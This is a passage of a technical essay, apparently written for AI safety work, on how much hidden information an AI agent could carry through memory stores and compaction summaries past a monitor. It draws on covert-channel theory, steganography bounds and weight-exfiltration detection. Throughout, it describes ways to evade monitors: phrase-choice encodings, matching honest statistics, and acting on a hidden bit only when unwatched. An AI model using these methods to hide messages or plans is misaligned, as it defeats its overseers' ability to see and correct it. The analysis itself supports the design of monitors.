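The two main providers have handled it differently. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a block that contains a summary in ordinary text. The model's default instructions are to write down anything that would help it continue, but developers can replace these instructions. They can also pause the system after the model writes the summary, so that a monitor can read it before the work continues.

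OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The forum post *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes earlier OpenAI documentation in which the user's messages stayed unchanged and a single encrypted item replaced the agent's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. A monitor who received only this shortened version would have lost most of the evidence of what the agent had done.

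Developers can turn this feature on for their own agents. Vercel, a cloud company whose gateway passes requests to OpenAI, reports that programming agents such as OpenAI's Codex call the compaction service automatically. The company running the agent can see that an encrypted item exists, how large it is and when it arrived. It can block the item, but it can't tell whether the contents are acceptable.

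The original conversation may still be available. *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that compaction changes only what the model receives and that the software keeps the full message history. A monitor with that history can read what went into the encrypted item but cannot tell what the item kept or whether the model added anything. The software can also have a model write a plain-text summary, and the developer can choose a different model to write it. But the recommended setting uses the provider's own method wherever one is available.

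Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction*, a proposal for how agents and the programs around them should communicate, includes an optional field for an unencrypted summary that users can read. This text should faithfully represent the summary that the agent keeps. The field would help with ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten instruction, but less with hidden content, because a monitor who can't decrypt the agent's summary can't check that the two match.

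The company with the nightly agent can avoid the problem by carrying only plain text from one session to the next and discarding encrypted items and caches when each session ends. The monitor can then read everything the next session receives, though it still has to judge the wording, and the agent may lose some useful detail.

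## How many hidden bits can a memory store carry?

A company can limit how much information an agent hides in a memory store without knowing how the agent encodes it, because a store with few possible contents can carry only a little. Under the assumptions below, a free-form nightly note could carry a 128-bit encryption key in one night, while a short form with fixed options would take 15 nights.

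### Counting the possible contents

If the agent can leave a store in N states that the receiver can tell apart, one write followed by one read carries at most log2 N bits, where log2 N is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach N. Two states can carry 1 bit, eight can carry 3 bits and 1,024 can carry 10 bits. The limit holds because each state can stand for only one message, so an agent choosing among 1,024 messages needs at least 1,024 states. This is true even if the agent and the receiver agreed in advance on a code that the monitor has never seen.

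N has to include everything the receiver can observe. If the agent can save ten files in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which can carry almost 22 bits. An eight-character file name made of lowercase letters and digits can carry 41 bits. If the company's software fixes the names and the order, only the text is left to count.

For text, counting every possible sequence of tokens gives far too loose a limit. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token could carry 16 bits, and a note of 650 tokens could carry 10,400 bits. But almost all possible notes of that length would be gibberish that the monitor would reject. N should count only the notes the monitor would accept. Nobody can list them all, so the company has to estimate how much choice the agent has.

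### Entropy, capacity and noise

The usual measure of choice is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A choice between two equally likely synonyms has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent uses one of them 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because the receiver could usually have guessed the word. Entropy is highest, at log2 N bits, when all N contents are equally likely, so the counting bound is the worst case.

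Noise reduces what gets through. If X is what the agent sends and Y is what the receiver observes, the mutual information between them is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, which comes from the noise. Capacity is the largest mutual information the agent can achieve by adjusting how often it sends each signal. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) apply these definitions in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* to a covert channel with two signals, one of which always arrives intact while the other is sometimes received as the first.

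An agent can signal through the gap that a blocked note leaves in the store. Suppose it sends one signal by writing a note the monitor approves and the other by writing one the monitor is sure to reject. Suppose also that faulty software loses half of the approved notes. The receiver then finds nothing on every night with a rejected note and on half of the nights with an approved one. The agent sends the most information by writing an approved note on 40% of nights, so the receiver finds a note on 20%. H(Y), the entropy of what the receiver finds, is then 0.72 bits per night. Noise accounts for 0.40 bits of this, so 0.32 bits per night get through.

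If the software loses only 10% of the notes, the capacity is 0.76 bits per night, and a 128-bit key takes about 168 nights. If it loses 90%, the capacity is 0.055 bits and the key takes more than six years. (A monitor would notice an agent whose notes kept needing rejection, but the same arithmetic applies to subtler signals.)

The receiver does not have to accept frequent errors to get these rates. Plus Magazine's *Information is noisy* explains Shannon's proof that a suitable code can make the error rate as small as the sender likes while keeping the transmission rate close to capacity. This result underlies Lampson's point that noise slows a sender who signals through the load on a machine but does not stop it. Noise helps most if the company also limits how long the channel stays open. At 0.055 bits per night, a store that the company closes after a year leaks about 20 bits.

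Gligor advises analysts to ignore noise when they estimate a channel's maximum rate. Other programs can reduce the rate by up to about 75%, but nobody can rely on them to run at the right moment. For the same reason, the company should not count accidental faults in a memory store as a defence.

### Wording and meaning

Most of the information in an honest note is there for the next session to use, and the monitor understands it. To separate this from what the agent could hide, let E be the entry and M its visible meaning, which is everything the monitor understands from it. If the entry determines the visible meaning, then

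H(E) = H(M) + H(E | M).

H(E | M) measures how much choice of wording remains once the meaning is fixed. Suppose the monitor understands that a client wants more time, and the agent has eight equally likely ways to write this. The choice of wording can then carry 3 bits. A receiver who also understands the meaning learns from the wording only which of the eight the agent picked, so H(E | M) is the most the agent can hide in the wording. If the company permitted only one wording for each meaning, this limit would be zero.

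A company that estimates this entropy from honest notes may underestimate how much an agent can hide. Honest writers prefer some phrasings to others, which lowers the entropy, but an agent that only has to satisfy a human monitor can use the rarer phrasings just as often. The limit then rises to log2 of the number of wordings the monitor would accept. The lower figure applies only if the agent must also match the statistics of honest notes. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for groups of agents, which can make their behaviour look more innocent only by sending less hidden information.

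A larger gap is that H(E | M) leaves out any message the agent sends through its choice of meaning. Suppose ten tasks are open and the note has room for three. The agent can pick three tasks in 120 ways, which can carry 6.9 bits, or 9.5 bits if the order also counts. Each of these notes is true, and the monitor understands every word, but it doesn't know that mentioning the Smith account instead of the Jones account stands for something else. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists an agent's choice among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings as a remaining covert channel, and does not claim to eliminate such channels completely.

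To include the choice of meaning, the company has to ask how much freedom the agent has once the facts of the day's work, F, are fixed:

H(E | F) = H(M | F) + H(E | M, F).

H(M | F) measures the agent's freedom to decide what to report. A rule such as "list every open task by due date" reduces it, provided someone checks the list against the facts. But every judgement about content that the company leaves to the agent increases it.

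### One night's note

The nightly note has a limit of 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens. If every second token is a choice between two equally acceptable words, each token can carry an average of 0.5 hidden bits. The note can then hide up to 650 × 0.5 = 325 bits, enough for two 128-bit keys.

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends on it directly. A company that uses this calculation should try several values.

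The company could replace the note with a form. Suppose the form has three fields: one with 4 options for the status of the work, one with 8 for the reason for any delay, and one with 16 for the next step. There are 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 possible forms, so each form carries at most 9 bits.

| Format of the note | Most bits per night | Nights to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 1 bit of choice per token | 650 | 1 |
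| Free text, 0.5 bits per token | 325 | 1 |
| Free text, 0.1 bits per token | 65 | 2 |
| Form with 4, 8 and 16 options | 9 | 15 |

The limit for the form is more dependable than the limits for free text because it counts every form the agent could submit. It therefore covers the choice of meaning as well as the choice of wording, and it doesn't rest on an estimate of how people write. If the company can check a field against its own records, the agent has even less freedom. *AgenticOS* recommends fixed templates and fields with listed options for highly sensitive work, but these restrict what the agent can pass to the next session to what the form has room for.

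The receiver does not need all 15 nights to recover the key. After 14 nights it has 126 bits and needs to try only four possibilities for the rest. A secret that is shorter or easier to guess than a random key takes less time. The number of nights a key takes also does not determine whether nine bits can do serious harm.

### How the total grows

If each entry has N possible contents, a series of T entries has N^T, so the total limit is T × log2 N bits, which grows in proportion to the number of writes. In a year, the form could carry 3,285 bits, enough for 25 keys. The free-form note could carry 118,625 bits, or about 15 kilobytes.

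These totals assume that an outside receiver sees every entry. If each note replaces the previous one and he reads the store only on the last day of the year, he gets at most 325 bits. If he reads it every night, he gets the full total. Rereading the same note gives him no additional bits.

The amount of hidden state that can build up depends more on how much text the next session can load. If the store keeps only the latest note, tonight's session can receive at most 325 hidden bits, however many sessions came before it. With the form, the limit is 9 bits, or 512 possible states, which is enough to count to 511 but not to pass on a detailed plan. If the store keeps every form and each session reads them all, the limit grows by 9 bits a night.

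The company also has to add up the bits that all its agents can send. A hundred agents that each submit one form a night can together send 900 bits a night to a receiver with access to all the stores. Gligor notes that the US evaluation criteria did not require analysts to combine separate channels, but he recommends combining them when assessing the threat in a particular setting.

### Why the official limits were in bits per second

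Those criteria, first published in 1983, set limits in bits per second. According to their section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a channel that can exceed 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced output. Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, and systems should, where possible, be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

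Millen recalls in his retrospective that the terminals were teletypes. By the time he wrote it, analysts knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were almost impossible to avoid. He also pointed out that even a slow channel can leak a short secret quickly. At 1 bit per second, a 512-bit key leaks in less than nine minutes.

Gligor writes that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second do not come from any specific policy. He gives two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In the first, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" level, would leak fewer than 0.2% of the images in an hour, which Gligor considers a negligible threat. In the second, a system generates 64-bit keys that remain in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would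 leak a key in less than 11 minutes.

The calculation behind such rates is a version of the counting bound. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that a sender can transmit in exactly t seconds. The capacity is the value that log2 N(t) / t approaches as t grows. The formula divides by time because some signals take longer than others. In one noiseless example from Moskowitz and colleagues, a 0 takes one unit of time and a 1 takes two. A sender who uses them equally often sends 0.67 bits per unit, but can reach the capacity of 0.69 by sending 0 more often.

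Gligor measured real channels this way. On one computer running Secure Xenix, the channel that encodes bits in whether a directory is empty had a capacity of 0.512 bits per second. That is below the guideline's limit of 1 bit per second, but it is enough to send a 128-bit key in just over four minutes.

A rate per second is even less suitable for an agent's memory. Spread over a day, the 325 bits in the nightly note are less than 0.004 bits per second. This is about one twenty-seventh of the guideline's threshold for being able to record a channel's use, but the note can still leak two keys every night. If the agent ran once a week, the rate would fall to a seventh, but each note would carry just as much. The receiver can also wait days to read the note without losing any of it.

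Gligor adds that rates normally apply to channels a sender can use indefinitely, but that a channel which moves a large fixed amount of data and then disappears still needs analysis. A stored note is closer to this second kind. The company should therefore limit the bits in each entry and the total number of bits a receiver can collect, and use the rate only to work out how long it has to respond.

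### Limiting leaks by replaying the model

The figure of 0.5 bits per token was an assumption, but researchers have calculated a limit from real models in one setting. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over an inference server, the machine that runs a language model and returns its answers. The attacker tries to steal the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, while an accomplice outside sends prompts and collects the replies.

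Their defence relies on the server's token choices being repeatable. The software chooses each token using pseudorandom numbers determined by a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. A separate, trusted server does this for a random selection of logged answers and looks for tokens that an honest server would not have chosen. To save time, it runs the whole answer through the model in one pass and checks each token against the text before it.

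Replay does not reproduce the output perfectly, because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. The attacker can hide information at the remaining points by choosing a token that rounding could also have produced.

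The trusted server therefore estimates how likely each token is to result from honest rounding and accepts those above a threshold. If it would accept A different tokens at some position, an attacker who wants to escape detection can send at most log2 A bits there. One acceptable token allows no hidden information, and two allow 1 bit. This is the counting bound applied to the tokens the server would accept. Adding these limits across all positions gives a limit for the whole answer, whatever code the attacker uses.

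The estimate is imperfect, so the method adds a second check. A token that fails the threshold is "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few choices, and "dangerous" otherwise. If the cut-off is the top eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that an attacker who could have stolen a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

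The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rate is the share of honest tokens that the method wrongly labels dangerous. On average, a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% there would be one in every 20 such answers. The abstract may be missing a percent sign, since the paper plots these rates on a percentage scale, but the text does not confirm this.

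The guarantee also requires that the trusted server and the logs are secure, that the attacker does not know which answers will be checked, and that there is no other channel, such as timing. The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its threat model allows the outside accomplice to choose them, but the paper assumes in an appendix that no attacker can choose or influence them, because choosing a seed would be a way to send information.

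Weights are an easy secret to protect this way because they are so large. Elsewhere the paper uses about 16 bits per token as the maximum without a check. If the 0.5% refers to that maximum, about 0.08 bits per token remain. A 650-token note could then carry 52 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take three nights.

A follow-up that shares one author with the paper confirms that small secrets remain exposed. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first turned the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. The alarm missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed, and it went off on nearly every stream of 250 honest answers. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine results across answers, so this tests one way to use their method. Still, even at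 a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 250 answers of 500 tokens each would produce about a dozen false alarms.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues then built a test that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It detected every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the experiments. An attacker who knew the seed could do better by altering only near-ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering the alarm. At that rate, a 650-token note carries about 20 bits, and a 128-bit key takes seven nights to send.

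All of this concerns a server that changes the model's output. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Similarly, if the nightly agent's model has itself learnt to hide content in its notes, an uncompromised server produces the hidden content too. The trusted server replays the session with the same seed, gets the same note and detects no discrepancy.

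The replay limit for such a note can be close to zero even though the note leaks a secret. The trusted server has the customer file, the prompt and the seed, so it can predict almost every token. The receiver doesn't have the customer file, so it can learn about the file from the same tokens. To limit this kind of leak, the company has to count the notes that the agent could have written from different customer files, as it did with the 512 forms.

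## Does a low limit on hidden bits also limit the harm?

The 9-bit form delays the leak of a 128-bit key by two weeks, but it doesn't protect a secret that fits into one bit, such as whether a client is about to default on a loan. A limit on hidden bits therefore protects long secrets much better than short ones, and an agent that understands what it is reading can pick out the short ones.

Schroeder de Witt's 2026 note is about this problem. He accepts the capacity limits but disputes people's inference that a small leak can do only a little damage.

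### Choosing what to leak

A program that leaks one randomly chosen bit of a client's file will probably reveal something trivial, such as whether the client's house number is odd. An agent that reasons about consequences can work out which fact would do the most damage and leak that one. Schroeder de Witt calls such a sender strategic.

The receiver still has to know which fact the bit refers to. Naming one fact out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which is more than the form can carry, but the agents may not have to name it. A Schelling point is a choice that people make independently because each expects the others to find it obvious. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Two agents that know how lending works might both treat whether the borrower will default as the obvious thing to report about a loan file, so the channel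 would have to carry only the answer.

Schroeder de Witt partly agrees with the possible objection that this is just compression, with shared knowledge serving as the codebook. Capacity limits already allow for any code. But he is concerned that a strategic sender chooses what the compressed message keeps according to the damage it will do.

### When a limit on bits is enough

In his account, a low limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

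1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The company with the nightly agent would struggle to establish either of the first two. It has no complete specification of the agent to check, and if the receiver is the next night's session, the sender and receiver run the same model and have almost all the same information.

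Whether the third condition holds depends on the secret. Suppose the customer file contains a 128-bit key and enough information for the agent to tell whether a client will default. After one form, 2¹¹⁹ keys are still possible, so the condition holds for the key, and it continues to hold for 14 nights. Whether the client will default has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so the agent can report it on the first night and have 8 bits left for other facts.

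Meeting the third condition may not be enough to limit the harm. The faulty store that loses half of all approved notes has a capacity of 0.32 bits per night. Suppose a client is as likely to default as not, and the agent writes an acceptable note if the client will default and an unacceptable one otherwise. The capacity is well below the 1 bit of entropy in whether the client will default. Yet a note gets through in a quarter of all cases, and the receiver then knows for certain that the client will default. The company should instead use the stricter requirement stated elsewhere in Schroeder de Witt's note, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

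Capacity limits still work well when serious harm requires leaking many bits. If the damage comes from leaking the complete records of 10,000 clients, a channel that carries 9 bits a night can do little of it. For short secrets, the company can try to keep the damaging fact out of the session so that the agent can't leak it. This can take more than removing one field from a file, because the agent may infer the default from a series of missed payments.

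### One bit between sessions

The same argument applies to hidden state. Nine bits are too few to describe a detailed plan, but the agent may not have to describe one. Two sessions of the same model with the same task might each come up with the same two plans, such as carrying on as usual or e-mailing the customer file to an outside address. The first session can then use one hidden bit to signal which plan the next should follow, perhaps based on whether the monitor has stopped reading the notes closely.

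Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work in game theory, in which a mediator coordinates players by sending each a short private recommendation. The recommendation can be short because the players already know their options.

Shrinking the form helps here only if it leaves one possible content, which makes the form useless as a note. The company gains more by limiting what the next session can do. If that session cannot send e-mail, the second plan fails whatever the value of the hidden bit. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that a security argument has to cover which harmful actions remain possible after any message that might get through.

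### Short messages through a channel with zero capacity

Security researchers had noticed long before that capacity can be a poor guide to the danger of short messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, described a noiseless channel that slows down each time someone uses it. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on, so n bits take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

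Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. This rate approaches zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. A sender can still get 4 bits through in 15 ticks without error. A yes-or-no fact takes one tick, while a 128-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ − 1. The paper's other example also has zero capacity, although it delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

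Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" for use alongside capacity. With it, the owner of a system specifies how long a leaked message they will tolerate, and how quickly and accurately it may get out. The owner can tighten these limits for more sensitive data.

By this criterion, the company shouldn't rely on noise to protect a short fact. If the faulty store loses 90% of approved notes, its capacity is only 0.055 bits per night. Suppose the agent sends the same signal about the default every night, and the monitor does not react to the rejected notes. After one night, the receiver can guess the answer correctly 55% of the time. If the answer is yes, the chance that at least one note has survived after 18 nights is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Averaged over both answers, the receiver is then right about 92% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the fact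 would stay secret anyway, which a capacity figure doesn't take into account.

The 9-bit limit on the form is not a long-run average, so it avoids the mistake that Moskowitz and Kang identified. Schroeder de Witt's objection still applies to the form, because even a correct bit count gives the same weight to a house number and a default.

### Measuring leakage by the chance of a correct guess

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. By 2009, most researchers in the field measured this with Shannon entropy. Smith showed in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that this measure can rate the more dangerous of two leaks as the smaller one.

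His example, applied to a random 128-bit key, compares two programs. One prints the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints the number 1. The other always prints the last 17 bits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second leaks 17, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second's output has a 2⁻¹¹¹ chance of guessing the key.

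Smith proposed measuring this chance directly. The vulnerability of a secret X is the probability that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try:

V(X) = maxₓ P(X = x).

The min-entropy of X is −log₂ V(X), and the leakage is how much seeing the output reduces it. Under this measure the first program leaks about 125 bits and the second leaks 17, which ranks them correctly.

If every value of the secret is equally likely and the output depends only on the secret, the vulnerability after the leak is the number of possible outputs divided by the number of possible secrets. For the key and the form, this is 512 / 2¹²⁸, or 2⁻¹¹⁹. The table compares the key with the default, again assuming a 50% chance of a default.

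| Secret | Chance of a correct guess before the form | Chance after the form | Min-entropy leakage | Increase in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹¹⁹ | 9 bits | Less than 2⁻¹¹⁹ |
| Default, yes or no | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 |

The key still looks like the larger problem under min-entropy leakage, because that measure depends on the ratio between the two chances. The last column uses the difference between them, which matches the harm better.

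### Measuring leakage by what the receiver gains

An attacker may also benefit without learning the exact secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced the gain function, which assigns a value to each possible guess for each possible secret. It can give credit for guessing part of a secret or one property of it, such as whether a client will default. Leakage is then the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the attacker's best expected gain.

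*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues), argues for also measuring leakage by the difference between an attacker's chances of success before and after. Their example is a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one of them. An attacker who wants the whole database improves his chance from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. An attacker who wants any one password goes from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, which counts as 10 bits of leakage, but only the second attacker gains anything useful.

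Suppose the receiver would earn $100,000 from guessing the default correctly and $1 billion from guessing the key. One form then raises his expected earnings by $50,000 if it reports the default, but by far less than a cent if it carries 9 bits of the key.

The ratio is still useful because it gives a guarantee against every code. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, a 2013 set of slides by Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, summarises the 2012 paper's "miracle" theorem: for any gain function with values from 0 to 1, the leakage is at most the channel's min-capacity, which is its largest possible min-entropy leakage. A form with 512 possible contents has a min-capacity of at most 9 bits. So whatever the agent chooses to leak, the form can raise the receiver's expected gain by at most a factor of 512.

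A low limit on bits therefore limits the harm only relative to what the receiver could have achieved by guessing. His chance of guessing the key is so small that it stays negligible even when multiplied by 512. But if he wants to know which one of 1,000 clients is about to default, one form can raise his chance of naming the right client from 0.1% to 51.2%. He already has a 50% chance of guessing the answer to the yes-or-no question, so capping the increase at a factor of 512 does not limit the harm.

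The guarantee also fails if a wrong guess carries a penalty, as it may for hidden state. Suppose e-mailing the customer file is worth 1 if nobody is watching and −10 if the monitor catches it, and the two cases are equally likely. A session that can't tell them apart does best by doing nothing, for a gain of 0. If one hidden bit records whether the monitor is watching, the session can send the file only in the safe case, for an expected gain of 0.5. Multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0, so no factor can bound this increase. Alvim and colleagues exclude negative gains from their ratio measure because of this kind of problem.

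### Who chooses the damaging fact?

Gain functions can already give a default more weight than a house number. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that research on them separated leakage from harm and that it includes games in which attackers choose their actions. But he says the person who builds the model normally specifies in advance what the attacker values. The strategic confinement argument adds agents that can choose the damaging fact themselves after reading the data, using shared knowledge that the monitor lacks.

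This is true of an analysis that uses one fixed gain function, but Alvim and colleagues also calculate the worst case over all gain functions, for when nobody knows what the attacker values or will value later. Their example is someone's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal until researchers link that food to a disease. A company that uses the worst case doesn't need to predict the agent's choice. But the result for the form is discouraging, because one form is always enough to fully answer some question with 512 equally likely answers.

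The contrast with ordinary programs is also weaker than the note suggests. Schroeder de Witt writes that nothing makes a specified program select a credit score over an arbitrary fragment of the record. But Lampson wanted to confine any program, including one written to steal data, and its owner could easily have written it to look for credit scores. Inferring low harm from low leakage was therefore already unsafe in 1973. Learnt agents make it less safe because they can recognise a damaging fact without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for, even in a kind of file their developers never considered.

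### What nobody has tested

The note makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. To support the claim that agents share enough knowledge to coordinate, Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work in which success seemed to depend on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. These results are only indirect evidence that agents would agree on the most damaging fact in a customer file.

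The agents also have to agree on a code. Suppose the sender uses "requested" to mean that the client will default. A receiver who reads it as the opposite will be misled, and one who doesn't know which meaning is intended learns nothing from the bit. Shared knowledge about lending isn't enough to establish the code. Two sessions of one model might happen to prefer the same code, and a receiver who later learns which clients defaulted could work it out from past notes. An outside party with neither advantage would find it much harder.

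Researchers could test both steps together by giving one agent a customer file and a form with two options, then giving a second agent only the completed form. The agents could not agree on anything beforehand. If the second agent guessed the most damaging fact more often with the form than without it, that would support the central step of the argument. Repeating the test with two different models would show how much the result depends on the agents being copies of each other.

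## Can a monitor that reads every stored entry detect hidden content?

Limiting the number of bits in a note does not reveal whether the note hides anything, but reading it might. Reading every entry catches an agent that writes its plans in plain language, and it can catch one whose code changes the way it normally writes. It may miss an agent whose notes look just like honest ones, and researchers have proved that, under some assumptions, it must miss such an agent.

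### The case for reading

Suppose the model's weights are fixed and, when a session ends, the company erases the context, temporary files, caches and everything else except the store. Any plan or other information that the agent carries from one session to the next must then go through the store, where the company can read it, log it and compare it with earlier entries.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* to defend what they call language agents, which combine a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants recorded their observations in English and planned each day from those records. Anyone who reads the files can see what the agent intends to do, and a less capable AI system could read them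 automatically.

They also consider a future model that develops its own goals and slips them into the agent's plans. Because the model's weights do not change, it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information about that plan in the agent's memory. They conclude that this information "would not be secret".

The conclusion holds only if the stored sentences mean the same thing to the agent as to the reader. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a reason to expect this: nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and no way to tell what misleading text would achieve. This reason no longer holds for many agents. A model with Anthropic's memory tool checks its memory directory before it starts a task, so it can infer that later sessions will read what it saves.

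Reading every entry is still worthwhile, since most of the messages on OpenAI's unauthorised board were legible. But the argument shows only that a hidden plan must be somewhere in the store, and a reader can read it without recognising it.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of this situation in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In the nightly example, the prisoners are tonight's session and tomorrow's, and the warden is the monitor.

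The warden only has to decide whether a letter contains a hidden message. If he decides it does, he can refuse to deliver it without decoding it. To decide, he can compare the letter with the letters that innocent prisoners write.

Christian Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2004) measures how much such a comparison can reveal. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary notes and Q the distribution of notes with hidden messages. The relative entropy between them is

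D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x) / Q(x)).

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is zero if the distributions P and Q are identical and increases as they diverge. Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

This number limits every detector that looks only at the notes. A detector amounts to a list of notes that set off an alarm. Let α be the probability that an ordinary note is on the list, which is the false-alarm rate, and let β be the probability that a note with a hidden message is on it. The difference between β and α can't exceed the total variation distance TV(P, Q), defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any list of notes. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in turn, so

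β ≤ α + TV(P, Q) ≤ α + √(D(P‖Q) / 2).

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* gives an example in which the relative entropy between honest notes and notes with hidden content is 0.005. No detector's detection rate can then exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 5 percentage points, however much computing power it has. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest notes catches at most 6% of notes with hidden content.

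### One note and a hundred notes

Suppose honest notes say that the client "requested" more time on 70% of nights and "asked for" it on 30%. An agent that uses this choice to send a random bit each night will use the two phrases equally often. The total variation distance is 0.2, and the relative entropy is 0.082, which gives a limit of 0.203 on that distance. A monitor that flags every note with "asked for" catches 50% of the notes with a hidden bit but flags 30% of the honest ones. This difference of 20 percentage points is the largest advantage any monitor can get from one note.

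The monitor can detect hidden content more reliably by examining many notes together. If the choices on different nights are independent, the relative entropy of a series is the sum of the relative entropies of its notes. After 100 notes it is 8.2, and the limit no longer restricts the monitor's accuracy. The monitor could raise an alarm if "requested" appears in 58 or fewer of the 100 notes. This rule would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest agents and catch about 96% of those that use the phrases equally often.

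The agent can avoid this test by keeping to the 70-to-30 split. P and Q are then identical, so no number of notes will expose the agent, but it can send at most 0.88 bits per choice instead of 1. If the note contains 325 such choices, the agent can hide up to 286 bits a night.

### A monitor with limited computing power

Perfect security requires the sender to reproduce the distribution of ordinary messages exactly. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that a sender can hide messages from a monitor with limited computing power without matching that distribution exactly.

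A sender and receiver who share a secret key can hide messages in text so that no monitor with realistic computing power can distinguish it from innocent text with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This holds even if the monitor knows the method and the distribution of innocent text, as long as it doesn't know the key. The proof assumes that the sender can draw examples of what an innocent person might write next, and that these examples vary enough (the channel has enough entropy). It also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

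The proof starts with an imaginary sender and receiver who share an unlimited supply of truly random numbers. Random choices among innocent examples still look innocent, so reading them gives the monitor almost no evidence of a message. The proof then replaces the random numbers with numbers computed from a short key. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody without the key can efficiently tell these from random numbers. If the monitor could detect the messages after this change, it could also tell the computed numbers from random ones, which contradicts the assumption.

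The theorem shows that such a sender is possible, but not that a language model can act as one unaided. The method requires exact calculations that a model may be unable to do while it writes. An agent that can run code could have a program do them, but the company can log every command the agent runs.

### Where could the agent get a secret?

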